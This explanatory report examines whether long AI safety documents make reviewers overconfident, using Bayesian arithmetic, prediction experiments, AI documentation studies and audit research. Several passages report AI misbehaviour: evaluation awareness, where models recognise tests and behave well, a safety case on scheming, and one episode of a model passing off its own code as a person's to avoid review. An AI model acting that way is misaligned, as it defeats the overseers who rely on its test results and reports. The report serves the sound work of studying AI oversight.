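# When detailed AI safety documentation makes reviewers more confident than it should

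## What are AI safety documents, and when is a reviewer too confident in them?

An AI safety document is a report in which the developer of an AI model explains what the model can do and why the developer considers it safe enough to use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such documents, often on the day they release a model. Regulators, customers and outside researchers can rarely repeat the tests, so they judge the model largely by what its developer has written. In this report, "reviewers" means all of these people, as well as the developer's own staff who have to approve a release.

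A long and careful document may leave a reviewer more confident than its evidence justifies. Nobody appears to have run a direct experiment on this with expert reviewers of frontier models (the most capable ones). The documents themselves and some simple arithmetic show how the mistake could happen, but not how often it does.

### Four kinds of document

A model card is a developer's structured summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness as well as performance. They intended each card to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).

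Google DeepMind still roughly follows that approach. It describes model cards as "simple, structured overviews" (*Model cards*) and puts the full results in separate safety reports (*Frontier Safety*). A model card mostly helps customers decide whether a model is suitable for a particular job. Customers do seem to take some notice of the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. However, someone can download a model without having formed any view of its safety.

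A system card is a longer release report that covers a model together with its safeguards, safety tests and the decision to deploy it. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, describe how system cards have gradually replaced model cards among large developers, because a card about the model alone leaves out the system that people use. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, meaning the same trained network, so a card about the network alone would be identical for both. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to everyone, with added filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gives Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small group of vetted partners.

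Some reviewers work only from system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. The analysis was meant to assess the reporting, not to evaluate the models directly.

In a risk report, a developer argues how large a given risk from its models is, and why. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, along with reviews by an internal team and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company noted that no decision under its safety policy yet depended on the pilot. In February 2026 Anthropic issued the first full Risk Report under a new version of that policy. It covers the company's AI systems together, unlike a system card, which accompanies one release, and it weighs their capabilities against the precautions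 in force. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), presents its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. They run from "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to the claim that risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and a list of limitations follows.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They note that engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system, but complain that AI safety cases mostly begin once the model exists. The company or operator writes the case, and someone with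 the power to refuse approval is supposed to read it. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before any broad deployment, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, ConductAtlas' third-party summary of the company's rules.

A safety case is meant to support a decision, but in practice it can be hard to find out whether it was used for one. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims of its own. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research.

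A reviewer can also learn rather little about a document's contents from its name alone. Anthropic's August Risk Report has much of the structure of a safety case. Google DeepMind's short model cards omit material that Anthropic would put in a system card. Google DeepMind publishes some of that material elsewhere, for instance in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which assesses that model against the company's own risk framework.

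### How long the documents have become

OpenAI's first card was one page long. Khuu and colleagues counted the pages in ten of the company's cards, and some of their counts appear below alongside two documents from Anthropic.

| Document | Year | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 model card | 2019 | 1 |
| GPT-3 model card | 2020 | 1 |
| GPT-4 system card | 2023 | 60 |
| OpenAI o1 system card | 2024 | 52 |
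| GPT-5 system card | 2025 | 60 or 64 |
| GPT-5.1 card | 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex system card | 2026 | 31 |
| Anthropic's February Risk Report | 2026 | more than 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | 2026 | 317 |

(Khuu and colleagues give both figures for GPT-5. The Fable 5 card ran to 319 pages at launch by one reader's count, and the version that Anthropic revised in late June ends on page 317.)

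Only part of the 317-page card in the last row is evidence for safety. Benchmark scores in areas such as coding, healthcare and languages fill 56 pages, and another 34 cover the model's own welfare. The card ends with a list of web addresses that Anthropic blocked during one of the benchmarks. High scores matter to a safety judgement because a more capable model can do more damage, so if anything they make it harder to argue that the model is safe.

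Short documents need the same care. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to an earlier model's card for its known limitations and its approach to evaluation, so its length doesn't show how much testing the company did. Some documents also have no fixed length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page without page numbers, with roughly two-fifths as much text as the Fable 5 card. OpenAI published it on September 3 and by the end of the month had added appendices on two more models and a new line of agents.

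Hardly anyone reads all this from end to end. Mowshowitz, one of the most persistent readers of these documents, concentrates on what is new in each system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An earlier review in the same series, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says that a reader faced with 319 pages has to "say 'okay sure' and skip over various things." *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) had already raised the concern that technical reports of more than 50 pages would shut out readers without technical training. It reviewed 37 proposed formats for AI documentation and 21 empirical studies, and found only limited evidence directly linking documentation to better governance.

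### Quality, evidence and truth

A good document is clear, complete and consistent, and it discloses its gaps. Strong evidence is evidence that would be surprising if the safety claim were false. The claim is true or false regardless of what anyone has written about it. Readers often confuse the quality of the document with the strength of the evidence or the truth of the claim, which is understandable because the document is the only one of the three they can see.

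The risk rating in a safety document can change even when the evidence hasn't. When Anthropic published the Fable 5 system card in June 2026, it described alignment risk (roughly, the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model) as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the chapter being summarised. On June 25 it corrected the summary to "very low", although no test result had changed. In September, in the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" because of new evidence, as incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

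Neither edit shows how large the risk was in June. Whether the chance of catastrophe is low or very low, almost every day will pass without one, so events will rarely reveal that a reviewer has misjudged the level of risk.

OpenAI changed both the wording of the Astra card and the evidence in it within three weeks. On September 9 it added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", which improved the document without changing the evidence. On September 22 it changed the evidence by replacing scores on a health benchmark, after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

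A safety document can be well written but poorly supported by evidence, or the reverse. The reviewers of the scheming case praised its clear structure and thoughtful tests but questioned whether the evidence supported the argument. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* makes a similar point about system cards, which can be candid and detailed but show outsiders only part of how a test result led to a safety claim. Safety engineers call the extreme case "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues explain that it happens when an organisation treats the safety case as a form to fill in and stamp.

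### Overconfidence in numbers

Warranted confidence is the degree of belief that the evidence available to the reviewer supports. Overconfidence is confidence above that level, even if the model later turns out to be safe. The warranted level can differ between reviewers who have seen different evidence. Anthropic blacked out some text in its 2025 pilot before publishing it, so an employee who had read the full version and an outsider who had read the public one could hold different degrees of belief and both be justified.

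Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where the warranted level lies. Write $S$ for the safety claim and $E$ for a test result. In odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(\text{not }S\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid \text{not }S)}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the reviewer sees the result. It equals the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

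In an example with invented numbers, a model has a 0.95 chance of passing a safety test if the safety claim is true and a 0.40 chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A reviewer who began at 50% confidence, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of about 2.4 to 1 after the model passes, which is about 70% confidence.

Now suppose the developer reports five such tests, and the model passed all of them. If the tests are independent (once we know whether the claim is true, one test's result doesn't help predict another's), the reviewer can multiply by the ratio five times. $2.375^5$ is about 76, so the reviewer's confidence comes to about 99%.

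But if all five tests share one flaw and always agree, the probability of five passes is the same as for a single pass, 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is still about 2.4, and the probability that the claim is true is still about 70%. A reviewer who treats these tests as independent will put the chance that the claim is false at about 1 in 77, when it should be about 3 in 10.

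Real batteries of tests presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a modest shared flaw greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose that in one out of ten cases where the claim is false, the model recognises every test as a test and behaves well throughout. If the chance of passing any single test when the claim is false is still 0.40, as before, and the results are otherwise independent, five passes now justify about 88% confidence. The chance of passing every test when the claim is false can never drop below 0.10, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 10. A reviewer who starts at 50% therefore can't get beyond 91%, however many tests the model passes.

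This flaw has a real counterpart called evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic reports in the Fable 5 card that the model shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and does not always put it into words. The August Risk Report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The one-in-ten figure, however, is made up, and nobody can simply look up the true one.

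The same double counting can happen across documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states in its summary that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". A reviewer who reads both documents and becomes more confident because they agree has largely counted one assessment twice.

So a longer report can raise confidence without adding evidence. A developer can restate a result in the summary, the chapter and the conclusion, or run ten variants of a test that all share the same flaw, and the warranted odds will barely change. A full account of how a test worked may help a reviewer judge whether its likelihood ratio is nearer 2 or 20, and sometimes it exposes the shared flaw, but the reviewer should not count the account as another passed test. Psychologists have studied whether people grow more confident as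 they receive more information, though in other kinds of judgement.

The formula is more useful for framing the question than for answering it, because no one knows the true probabilities for a frontier model. The outside reviewers of the scheming case tried a version of the exercise, asking how strongly the test results supported each claim. The two who did the work valued how it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but found that the outputs "were not directly useful".

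### Too little confidence

A reviewer can also trust a sound document too little. If the five tests in the example really are independent, a reviewer who suspects a common flaw and stops at 70% confidence is underconfident by as much as the earlier reader was overconfident. As a result, a useful model may be held back, or reviewers may scrutinize the wrong system.

Reviewers can more easily mistake one company's silence for a good result when other companies are candid about their problems. Anthropic lists in the Fable 5 card five episodes in which its model fell short of a human researcher, including one where it tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. OpenAI says near the top of the Astra card that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These admissions are evidence and should count, but it is a mistake to mark both companies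 down for them while giving a competitor that published nothing the benefit of the doubt.

Reviewers should also consider how much they trust the developer. If a developer would have reported a pass whether or not its model was safe, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the reviewer's confidence that the model is safe. To become less confident, the reviewer needs a further reason, such as good grounds to think that a developer with a safe model would have produced a better report.

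## Does more information raise confidence more than accuracy?

More information often raises confidence more than accuracy, at least when experts predict things like horse races and football games. In several experiments, people grew steadily more confident in their predictions as they received more facts, but the predictions improved little or not at all. At least one experiment found the opposite. The few studies that used documentation for AI models mostly measured trust or preference, so they are hard to compare with these experiments.

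### Horses, football and basketball

The best-known experiment tested eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from charts of past performance. The psychologist Paul Slovic described it in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973). Each handicapper looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record, and chose the 5 he would most want to know, then the top 10, 20 and 40.

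The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, describes the rest of the procedure. Each handicapper received real data on 40 past races, without anything that would identify the horses, and predicted the top five finishers in order. He did this four times per race, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 of his chosen variables, and each time gave his confidence as a percentage.

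Collins reports in *Additional information* that, with five variables, the handicappers picked the winner in 17% of races and expected to pick it in 19%. Each race had ten horses, so they did better than guessing. With 40 variables they still picked 17% of the winners but expected to pick more than 30%. Three of the eight handicappers became less accurate with more information and two became more accurate, but all eight became more confident.

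Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. In the part of his talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), he reported that their two rankings of the same race differed more when they had more information. This inconsistency was a reason for them to be less confident, but they became more confident as they received more information.

The design biases the result somewhat. Each handicapper saw his favourite variables first, so the later ones had less to add. Slovic described the study as still under way, and the CIA chapter cites it as an unpublished manuscript.

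*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies with the same general pattern of results. In one, which the psychologist Art Markman describes for The Health Care Blog, people who knew college football well predicted the results of games from team statistics, without knowing which teams were playing. They started with six performance measures for each team and received six more at a time until they had 30.

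| Experts and information | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handicappers, 5 variables | 17% | 19% |
| Handicappers, 10 variables | 17% | 24% |
| Handicappers, 40 variables | 17% | over 30% |
| Football experts, 6 measures per team | 63% | 68% |
| Football experts, 30 measures per team | 67% | 79% |

The extra football statistics may have made participants' predictions slightly more accurate, but participants overestimated the improvement. By the end, they expected to get about one game in five wrong, but they got about one in three wrong.

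Extra information can also make predictions less accurate. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict professional basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score. Half of the participants also learned the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident but less accurate, because the fans then paid less attention to the statistics. This was partly because they preferred to bet on familiar teams. When betting real money, fans who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

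An older experiment by Stuart Oskamp, which the CIA chapter also recounts, comes closest to reviewing a report. Oskamp gave 32 psychologists a case file on one fairly normal person, in four chronological parts. After each part, they answered questions about the person, 25 in all, with known answers. Like reviewers, they had to judge their subject from what the file contained. Their confidence rose strongly from part to part, but their accuracy hardly changed.

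### Why confidence runs ahead

Tsai and colleagues think that people fail to correct for their own limits. Thirty statistics contain more useful information than six, and a computer could probably use most of it. A person can combine only a few facts at once, so they make little use of the later statistics. But their confidence grows with the number of statistics they receive, as if they had used them all in the prediction.

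There is decent evidence that experts misjudge how much information they use. In one experiment in the CIA chapter, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given each financial indicator. The researchers also inferred the weights statistically from the predictions. These inferred weights described the analysts' behaviour better than their own explanations did, and typically involved fewer factors. According to the chapter, there have been at least eight studies of this type, in several fields. Klein and O'Brien found something similar in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018), even though the forecasters knew exactly what the task would involve.

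One suggested reason is that we remember having thought about each factor at some point, but don't notice that we rarely weigh more than one or two together. Someone reviewing a system card, for example, might remember reading the chapters on biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and so feel that the verdict rests on all three, even if it rests only on two charts and the summary.

Limited capacity is one possible explanation. Markman points to another, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a conclusion already held. Statistics about a team rarely all agree, so someone with 30 of them can more easily pick ones that fit a hunch. Effort may also matter. *Confidence and Accuracy in Concurrent and Predictive Judgments of Performance* reports that people became more confident when they had put in more effort and had more experience of the task, while their accuracy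 sometimes stayed the same. The amount of relevant information had only a small effect, though the study had little statistical power to detect one. If effort is the main cause, a reviewer who reads all 317 pages is more at risk of overconfidence than one who skims.

In *On the Genesis of Confidence*, Gill, Swann and Silvera found that a richer mental picture of someone's personality makes people more confident in their impression, even when it is no more accurate, because the judgement comes more easily. "Pseudorelevant" information, which only seems to bear on the question, enriched the picture, but plainly irrelevant information did not. If the same holds for safety documents, an appendix of blocked web addresses probably won't make a reader overconfident. Ten variants of one flawed test are more likely to, because they look like evidence.

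The CIA chapter distinguishes information that improves an analyst's accuracy from information that mostly raises confidence. Accuracy improves when the analyst gets better values for the few variables that matter, or learns which variables matter and how they relate. It improves very little with more detail about something already considered, or with information about minor variables. Most of what analysts receive is of this second kind, but it still makes them more confident because the conclusion seems well supported. In a safety document, an eleventh test of the same kind as the first ten mostly adds detail, while a finding that the model can recognise when it is being tested changes how a reviewer should interpret all the tests.

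### The evidence on the other side

Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, found that overconfidence fell as people received more information. They asked some participants for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, with a 5% chance that the value fell below it and a 5% chance that it fell above.

Participants gave ranges that were too narrow, which is the usual result. Moore and Healy note in *Trouble With Overconfidence* that ranges meant to contain the answer 90% of the time contain it less than half the time. But the participants who had more information gave wider ranges and made more accurate predictions. Those with little information made more extreme estimates and seemed surer of them.

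Two years later, the same researchers offered what is probably the best explanation of the conflict. *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information* (Peterson and Pitz, 1988) separated a person's confidence that a prediction is right from the range of values the person considers possible. Across four experiments, extra information increased both. So someone can become surer of a prediction while accepting that the true value might be further from it. These two answers don't fit together, and the researchers point out that the widening range is inconsistent with statistical theory.

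They suggest that people use information differently depending on the question. When people are asked for a range, they use the facts to think of possible outcomes, and more facts suggest more outcomes. When they are asked how sure they are, they look for reasons a prediction should be accurate, and having plenty of information seems like one.

The handicappers and the football experts were answering the second question, as is a reviewer who has to say whether a model is safe enough. A reviewer who has to give the highest and lowest plausible failure rates for a safeguard is closer to the participants in the 1986 study, and might become less overconfident by reading more. Nobody seems to have tested this with safety documents.

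Another difference between the experiments makes some of the gloomy results look less relevant to AI. Peterson and Pitz found in 1988 that information raised confidence especially when the same person made judgements with different amounts of it. The handicappers and football experts did this, and as they received more facts they may have felt that their confidence ought to grow too. Someone who receives one long system card has no short version to compare it with, so the effect could be smaller. This objection applies less to the basketball experiment, since only half of the participants learned the names.

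The starting points also differed. Handicappers with five variables were almost perfectly calibrated (their confidence matched their success rate), so any gain in confidence without a gain in accuracy had to make their calibration worse. People who start with ranges that are much too narrow have a lot of room to improve.

The effect of added information also depends on its content. The CIA chapter warns against taking the experiments at face value, because contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence and some new information does improve accuracy. *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) defends gathering more information more strongly, arguing that people rarely "overthink" an estimate and that nobody gets criticised for using too large a sample. In its experiments, people inclined to look for reasons why they might be wrong made more accurate forecasts.

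These people decided for themselves what to look up, and even the handicappers chose their own variables. The developer chooses what goes into a system card, so a reviewer looking for contradictory evidence can find only what the developer included, unless the reviewer can also run tests or talk to the staff.

The experiments make it plausible that long documents raise confidence too much, but the size of the effect in football (an 11-point rise in confidence for a 4-point rise in accuracy) can't be carried over to AI. Football experts see results every week and can learn how good their predictions are. Reviewers of frontier models get almost no such feedback, which is a reason to expect worse calibration. But some of them are professionals whose job is to find fault, while the experts in these experiments were only trying to pick winners.

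### What researchers have tested on AI documentation

The most direct test of length used non-experts. In 2023 Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues gave people a shorter or a longer version of a model card. According to the summary in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), participants found the longer card harder to understand and interpret, but the shorter one slightly lowered their opinion of the AI's trustworthiness. This is what we would expect if longer documents raise confidence even when they are harder to follow. However, the effect was small, and perceived trustworthiness is an opinion with no right answer to compare it with. The longer card may also have contained facts that justified a better opinion.

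Bogucka and colleagues gave 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public either a one-card summary of an AI system's risks and benefits or a full impact assessment report. Everyone then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system's use. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The study is useful because it included professionals doing something like their real work and measured the quality of what they wrote. It doesn't settle whether the full report made people overconfident, because the quality of an email doesn't show whether its recommendation was right or how confident the writer was.

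Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, studied another change of format, a card that let readers try their own sentences on a language model and see how it performed on particular kinds of text. In hour-long interviews, ten specialists in machine learning, language processing or AI ethics gave their reactions to mock-ups of this card, a standard card and a report on the model's robustness. The researchers then built a working version and showed it to analysts without formal training in machine learning, bringing the total to 30 participants.

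The researchers argued for "productive skepticism", meaning that documentation should prompt readers to question a model and give them a way to do so. One of the specialists said that people without training in machine learning don't necessarily know what to look out for or what to ask. These are sensible design ideas, but the study did not compare anyone's trust with the model's actual performance. It also concerned a small model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Readers can check such a model in seconds by typing in a sentence, but few people can check a claim about bioweapons risk that way.

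Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared trust with performance. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data and recruited 418 people in the UK. Each participant rated their trust in 15 outputs from an AI that classifies images of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless, and estimated each output's accuracy. Those with the best estimates earned a small bonus. In the introduction, one group saw no example outputs, and three others saw two confident outputs, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

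The examples made no reliable difference, whether or not they made the AI look good. Only the warning about the AI's limits affected calibration, and it did so inconsistently. The researchers compared people's trust in the outputs with six measures of the AI's performance. After adjusting for differences between participants, they found that the group with the warning differed from the group without examples on three of the six measures. The warning had no significant effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system after the same adjustment.

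The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in calibration on individual cases, while the particular set of 15 cases a participant saw explained about 30%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that seeing a system work matters more than what people read beforehand. However, some of that 30% may result from measuring calibration as the gap between a participant's ratings and the AI's actual performance on that set. If everyone rates the AI at about 70%, the average in the study, regardless of the cases they see, the gap will depend mostly on which set they saw. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings alone.

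Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. This is not very surprising, as participants never learned which outputs were correct.

*User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) found that technical details can also change how far people accept an AI's judgments. In the study, 42 students did a practice job interview. Several days later, they saw what they believed were an AI's scores for how concise and how anxious their answers had been. Half had read that a graduate student built the system from a decision tree and 150 interview transcripts. The other half had read that Meta built it as a neural network, using 63 million news articles and over 100 transcripts. In fact, researchers had scored all the interviews by hand in the same way.

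Students with the more impressive description gave themselves ratings closer to the system's and were more likely to move their earlier ratings towards the system's. They also agreed more with its written advice and were more willing to follow it. The difference in reported trust was not statistically significant. With only 21 students in each group and six outcomes tested, the two results about ratings are the most reliable. They would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, but the two about advice would not.

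This isn't necessarily overconfidence. A system from a large company with far more training data probably is better than a student project, on average, so it's reasonable to give its scores more weight without evidence to the contrary. The descriptions were also false, which is a different problem from length. The experiment does show that a few technical details can change people's behaviour without clearly changing the trust they report. An experiment that measured only reviewers' reported trust in a document could miss this effect.

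The closest thing to evidence on expert reviewers comes from the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these lists contained many of the problems that the group later developed in six weeks of structured work. Reviewers with more experience in AI, AI evaluation and safety assurance spotted more of them.

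At the end, the team went back to the lists and found a few significant doubts it had never followed up. For instance, the case dealt with whether the model was able to scheme and largely left out whether it was inclined to. It also treated this ability as all or nothing, when it might be partial.

Experienced readers can quickly find flaws in a careful document, which is encouraging. But there were only six reviewers, and they were looking for problems after spending the previous week studying methods for analysing safety arguments. No second group read a shorter version for comparison. Nobody knows how many flaws the case contained, so we can't calculate what share the reviewers found.

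### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied the length or detail of a system card or safety case and measured the effect on expert reviewers' confidence. Researchers have run experiments on financial auditors and on ways of laying out safety arguments, but those answer somewhat different questions.

In the basic design, researchers would write up the same evidence about a fictional model in two documents, one of 10 pages and one of 150, and give each to a different group of professional reviewers of such documents. The same evidence warrants the same confidence, so if one group is clearly more confident than the other, at least one group has the wrong level of confidence. Researchers can conclude this without knowing how safe the model is.

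To find out which group is wrong, the experimenters would plant a flaw in half of the documents. A reviewer who notices the shared flaw from the earlier example of five safety tests should end up at 70% confidence instead of 99%, a difference of about 29 points. If the flaw lowers confidence by 20 points among readers of the short document but only 5 among readers of the long one, the extra pages have hidden the problem.

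Both versions have to reveal the flaw in the same words, or the researchers would only be testing who received the relevant sentence. A full description of how a test worked might also give reviewers good reason to change their minds about it, so it would be best to have two long versions, one padded with repetition and one with real detail about methods. If only the padded version makes reviewers overconfident, developers should cut the repetition and keep the detail.

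Reviewers should state how likely the safety claim is to be true, both before and after reading. They should also give a range for the failure rate, because of the two results from Peterson and Pitz. They should then decide whether to approve the model, because the students' behaviour in the interview experiment changed more clearly than their stated trust. Finally, they should list the flaws they found. The researchers would need to count false alarms as well as real flaws, since a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

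Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) set up a simulated market for AI products, varied how many of the products were poor and how much sellers had to disclose, and compared participants' choices with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Researchers could make a similar comparison by telling reviewers of the fictional model at the start what share of such models have a hidden defect, then calculating the right level of confidence for each version of the document.

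The main obstacle is the number of experts. Suppose that stated confidence varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between short and long documents at the usual 5% significance level. The number of reviewers they need in each group is about

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{20}{10}\right)^2 \approx 63$$

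A simple comparison of long and short documents would need roughly 126 reviewers. Testing whether length reduces the effect of a flaw on confidence requires four groups. The study would need about 125 reviewers per group, 500 in total, to detect a 10-point difference between the drop in confidence a flaw causes in long documents and the drop it causes in short ones. It would be hard to recruit that many people with real experience of frontier safety documents.

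Having each reviewer judge several documents would greatly reduce the number of reviewers needed, but this is also the arrangement in which information raised confidence most in the 1988 study. A reasonable compromise is to give each reviewer documents about different fictional models, without mentioning that length is being studied, and to check whether the results hold for the first document each one read.

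A time limit would also affect the results. If readers get one day for either document, those with the long one have less time for each page and may miss flaws for that reason alone. Real reviewers face deadlines too, so regulators and developers should care about this part of the effect. A second round without a limit would show whether the problem goes away when people have enough time. If readers of the long document then find more flaws and lower their confidence by the right amount, it would be better to give reviewers more time than to shorten the documents.

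## How do financial auditors treat documents and automated tests prepared by others?

Financial auditors do much the same job as reviewers of AI safety documents, and researchers have studied hundreds of them in experiments. The auditors were fairly good at noticing when a colleague had slanted a file, but worse at noticing when a file contained too little evidence. Many also did nothing when a test built by someone else gave a warning.

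Kent, Arnold and Schmee describe the usual sequence in an audit. Junior staff carry out a procedure, write up the evidence in the working papers (the audit's file) and reach a conclusion. A senior auditor then reviews the papers before they go to a manager. The senior didn't do the work and has to judge it mainly from the file. Someone at an AI company who has to approve a release based on colleagues' reports is in a similar position.

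An outsider reading a system card is more like an auditor reading an estimate by the client's management, because in both cases the writer belongs to the organisation being examined. Researchers have run experiments on this situation too.

### Files written to persuade

In 1997 the accounting researchers Rich, Solomon and Trotman described audit review as a form of persuasion. Preparers know that the reviewer will judge them by the audit file, so they have a reason to make the work look thorough and the conclusion look safe. They can do this without writing anything false, by emphasizing the evidence that supports the conclusion and saying little about the rest. Researchers call this "stylization". The reviewer, who has usually written such files too, knows about it and tries to allow for it.

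*Persuasion in Auditing* (Brown, 2021) describes a review of 98 articles about clients trying to persuade auditors and auditors trying to persuade each other.

Reviewers seem to be wary of slanted memos. In *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, Tan and Yip-Ow (2001) asked auditors to review a colleague's work on whether a client's major customer would pay what it owed. Some received a neutral memo, while others received one that emphasised the evidence for the colleague's conclusion and played down the evidence against it. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted.

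So a developer whose writing is too promotional may lose credibility with professional readers. But the reviewers could react only to slant they noticed, and a memo that omits all the contrary evidence might look neutral. Relying less on a slanted memo is also a fairly crude correction, since its conclusion may still be right.

Seniority alone doesn't solve the problem. *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers* (Tan and Trotman, 2003) studied whether reviewers caught errors in the conclusion and in the documentation when preparers might have taken more care over one than the other. The results depended on the reviewer's rank and on how alert the reviewer was to that possibility. Reviewers' expectations about where to find mistakes sometimes helped them and sometimes hindered them.

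### Three memos about a company with a fraud

Slant comes from what the writer chooses to emphasise. A document's format can also mislead, even when the writer is trying to be fair.

Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, gave auditors a case modelled on a real client that had experienced fraud. The auditors had to judge how well the company's control environment would prevent fraud. The control environment includes management's attitude to rules, the board's oversight and the way the company divides up responsibilities. Each auditor justified the judgement in one of three formats:

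- A supporting memo gave the evidence for the auditor's conclusion.
- A balanced memo gave the important evidence on both sides.
- A component memo also gave both sides, but separately for each part of the control environment.

Auditors who wrote a component memo thought the company was better protected against fraud than the other auditors did, even though the component memo sounds like the most careful of the three. The format also affected the judgements of the people who reviewed the memos.

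In a follow-up, *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors’ Ability*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis updated the case, which contained 126 items of evidence. They recruited 54 preparers, averaging about four years' experience, and 54 reviewers, averaging almost nine. After writing their memos, the preparers rated ten features of the company from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). Four were serious weaknesses, such as management's attitude towards overriding controls. Each reviewer then read one preparer's memo and ratings and rated the same features.

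| Memo | Items of evidence | Favourable items | Preparers' rating of the weaknesses | Reviewers' rating of the weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21.0 | 7.9 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| Balanced | 27.9 | 14.6 | 3.94 | 3.92 |
| Component | 51.9 | 33.4 | 5.61 | 4.60 |

(All figures are averages. A low rating is the better answer, because these really were problems.)

The writers of component memos recorded far more evidence than either of the other two groups but made worse judgements. Their ratings were also further from those of three audit partners who served as experts. All three groups gave similar ratings to the company's six strengths, so the component memo writers weren't simply more generous.

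The auditors who wrote component memos also recorded the most unfavourable evidence, yet they were the least worried by it. Subtracting the favourable items leaves about 18 others in their average memo, compared with about 13 in each of the other two kinds. The researchers attribute this to each item carrying less weight as the number of items grows. Even a troubled company usually has more strengths than weaknesses, so asking auditors to list everything mostly adds strengths.

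If this also happens with AI, a developer could disclose every weakness it knows of and still leave people less worried than they should be, by presenting the weaknesses among enough good results. Its own staff might be affected first, because in this experiment the format had its largest effect on the auditors who wrote the memos, before any reviewer had seen them.

The reviewers corrected most of the error. Preparers with component memos had rated the weaknesses about 1.7 points more favourably than the other preparers. The gap between the two groups' reviewers was about 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The correction depended largely on experience. Among reviewers of component memos, the more experienced half gave an average rating of 3.79 and the less experienced half 5.03. Each half had only about nine people, so these averages are rough, but a regression on all the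 pairs also found that experience mattered more with component memos.

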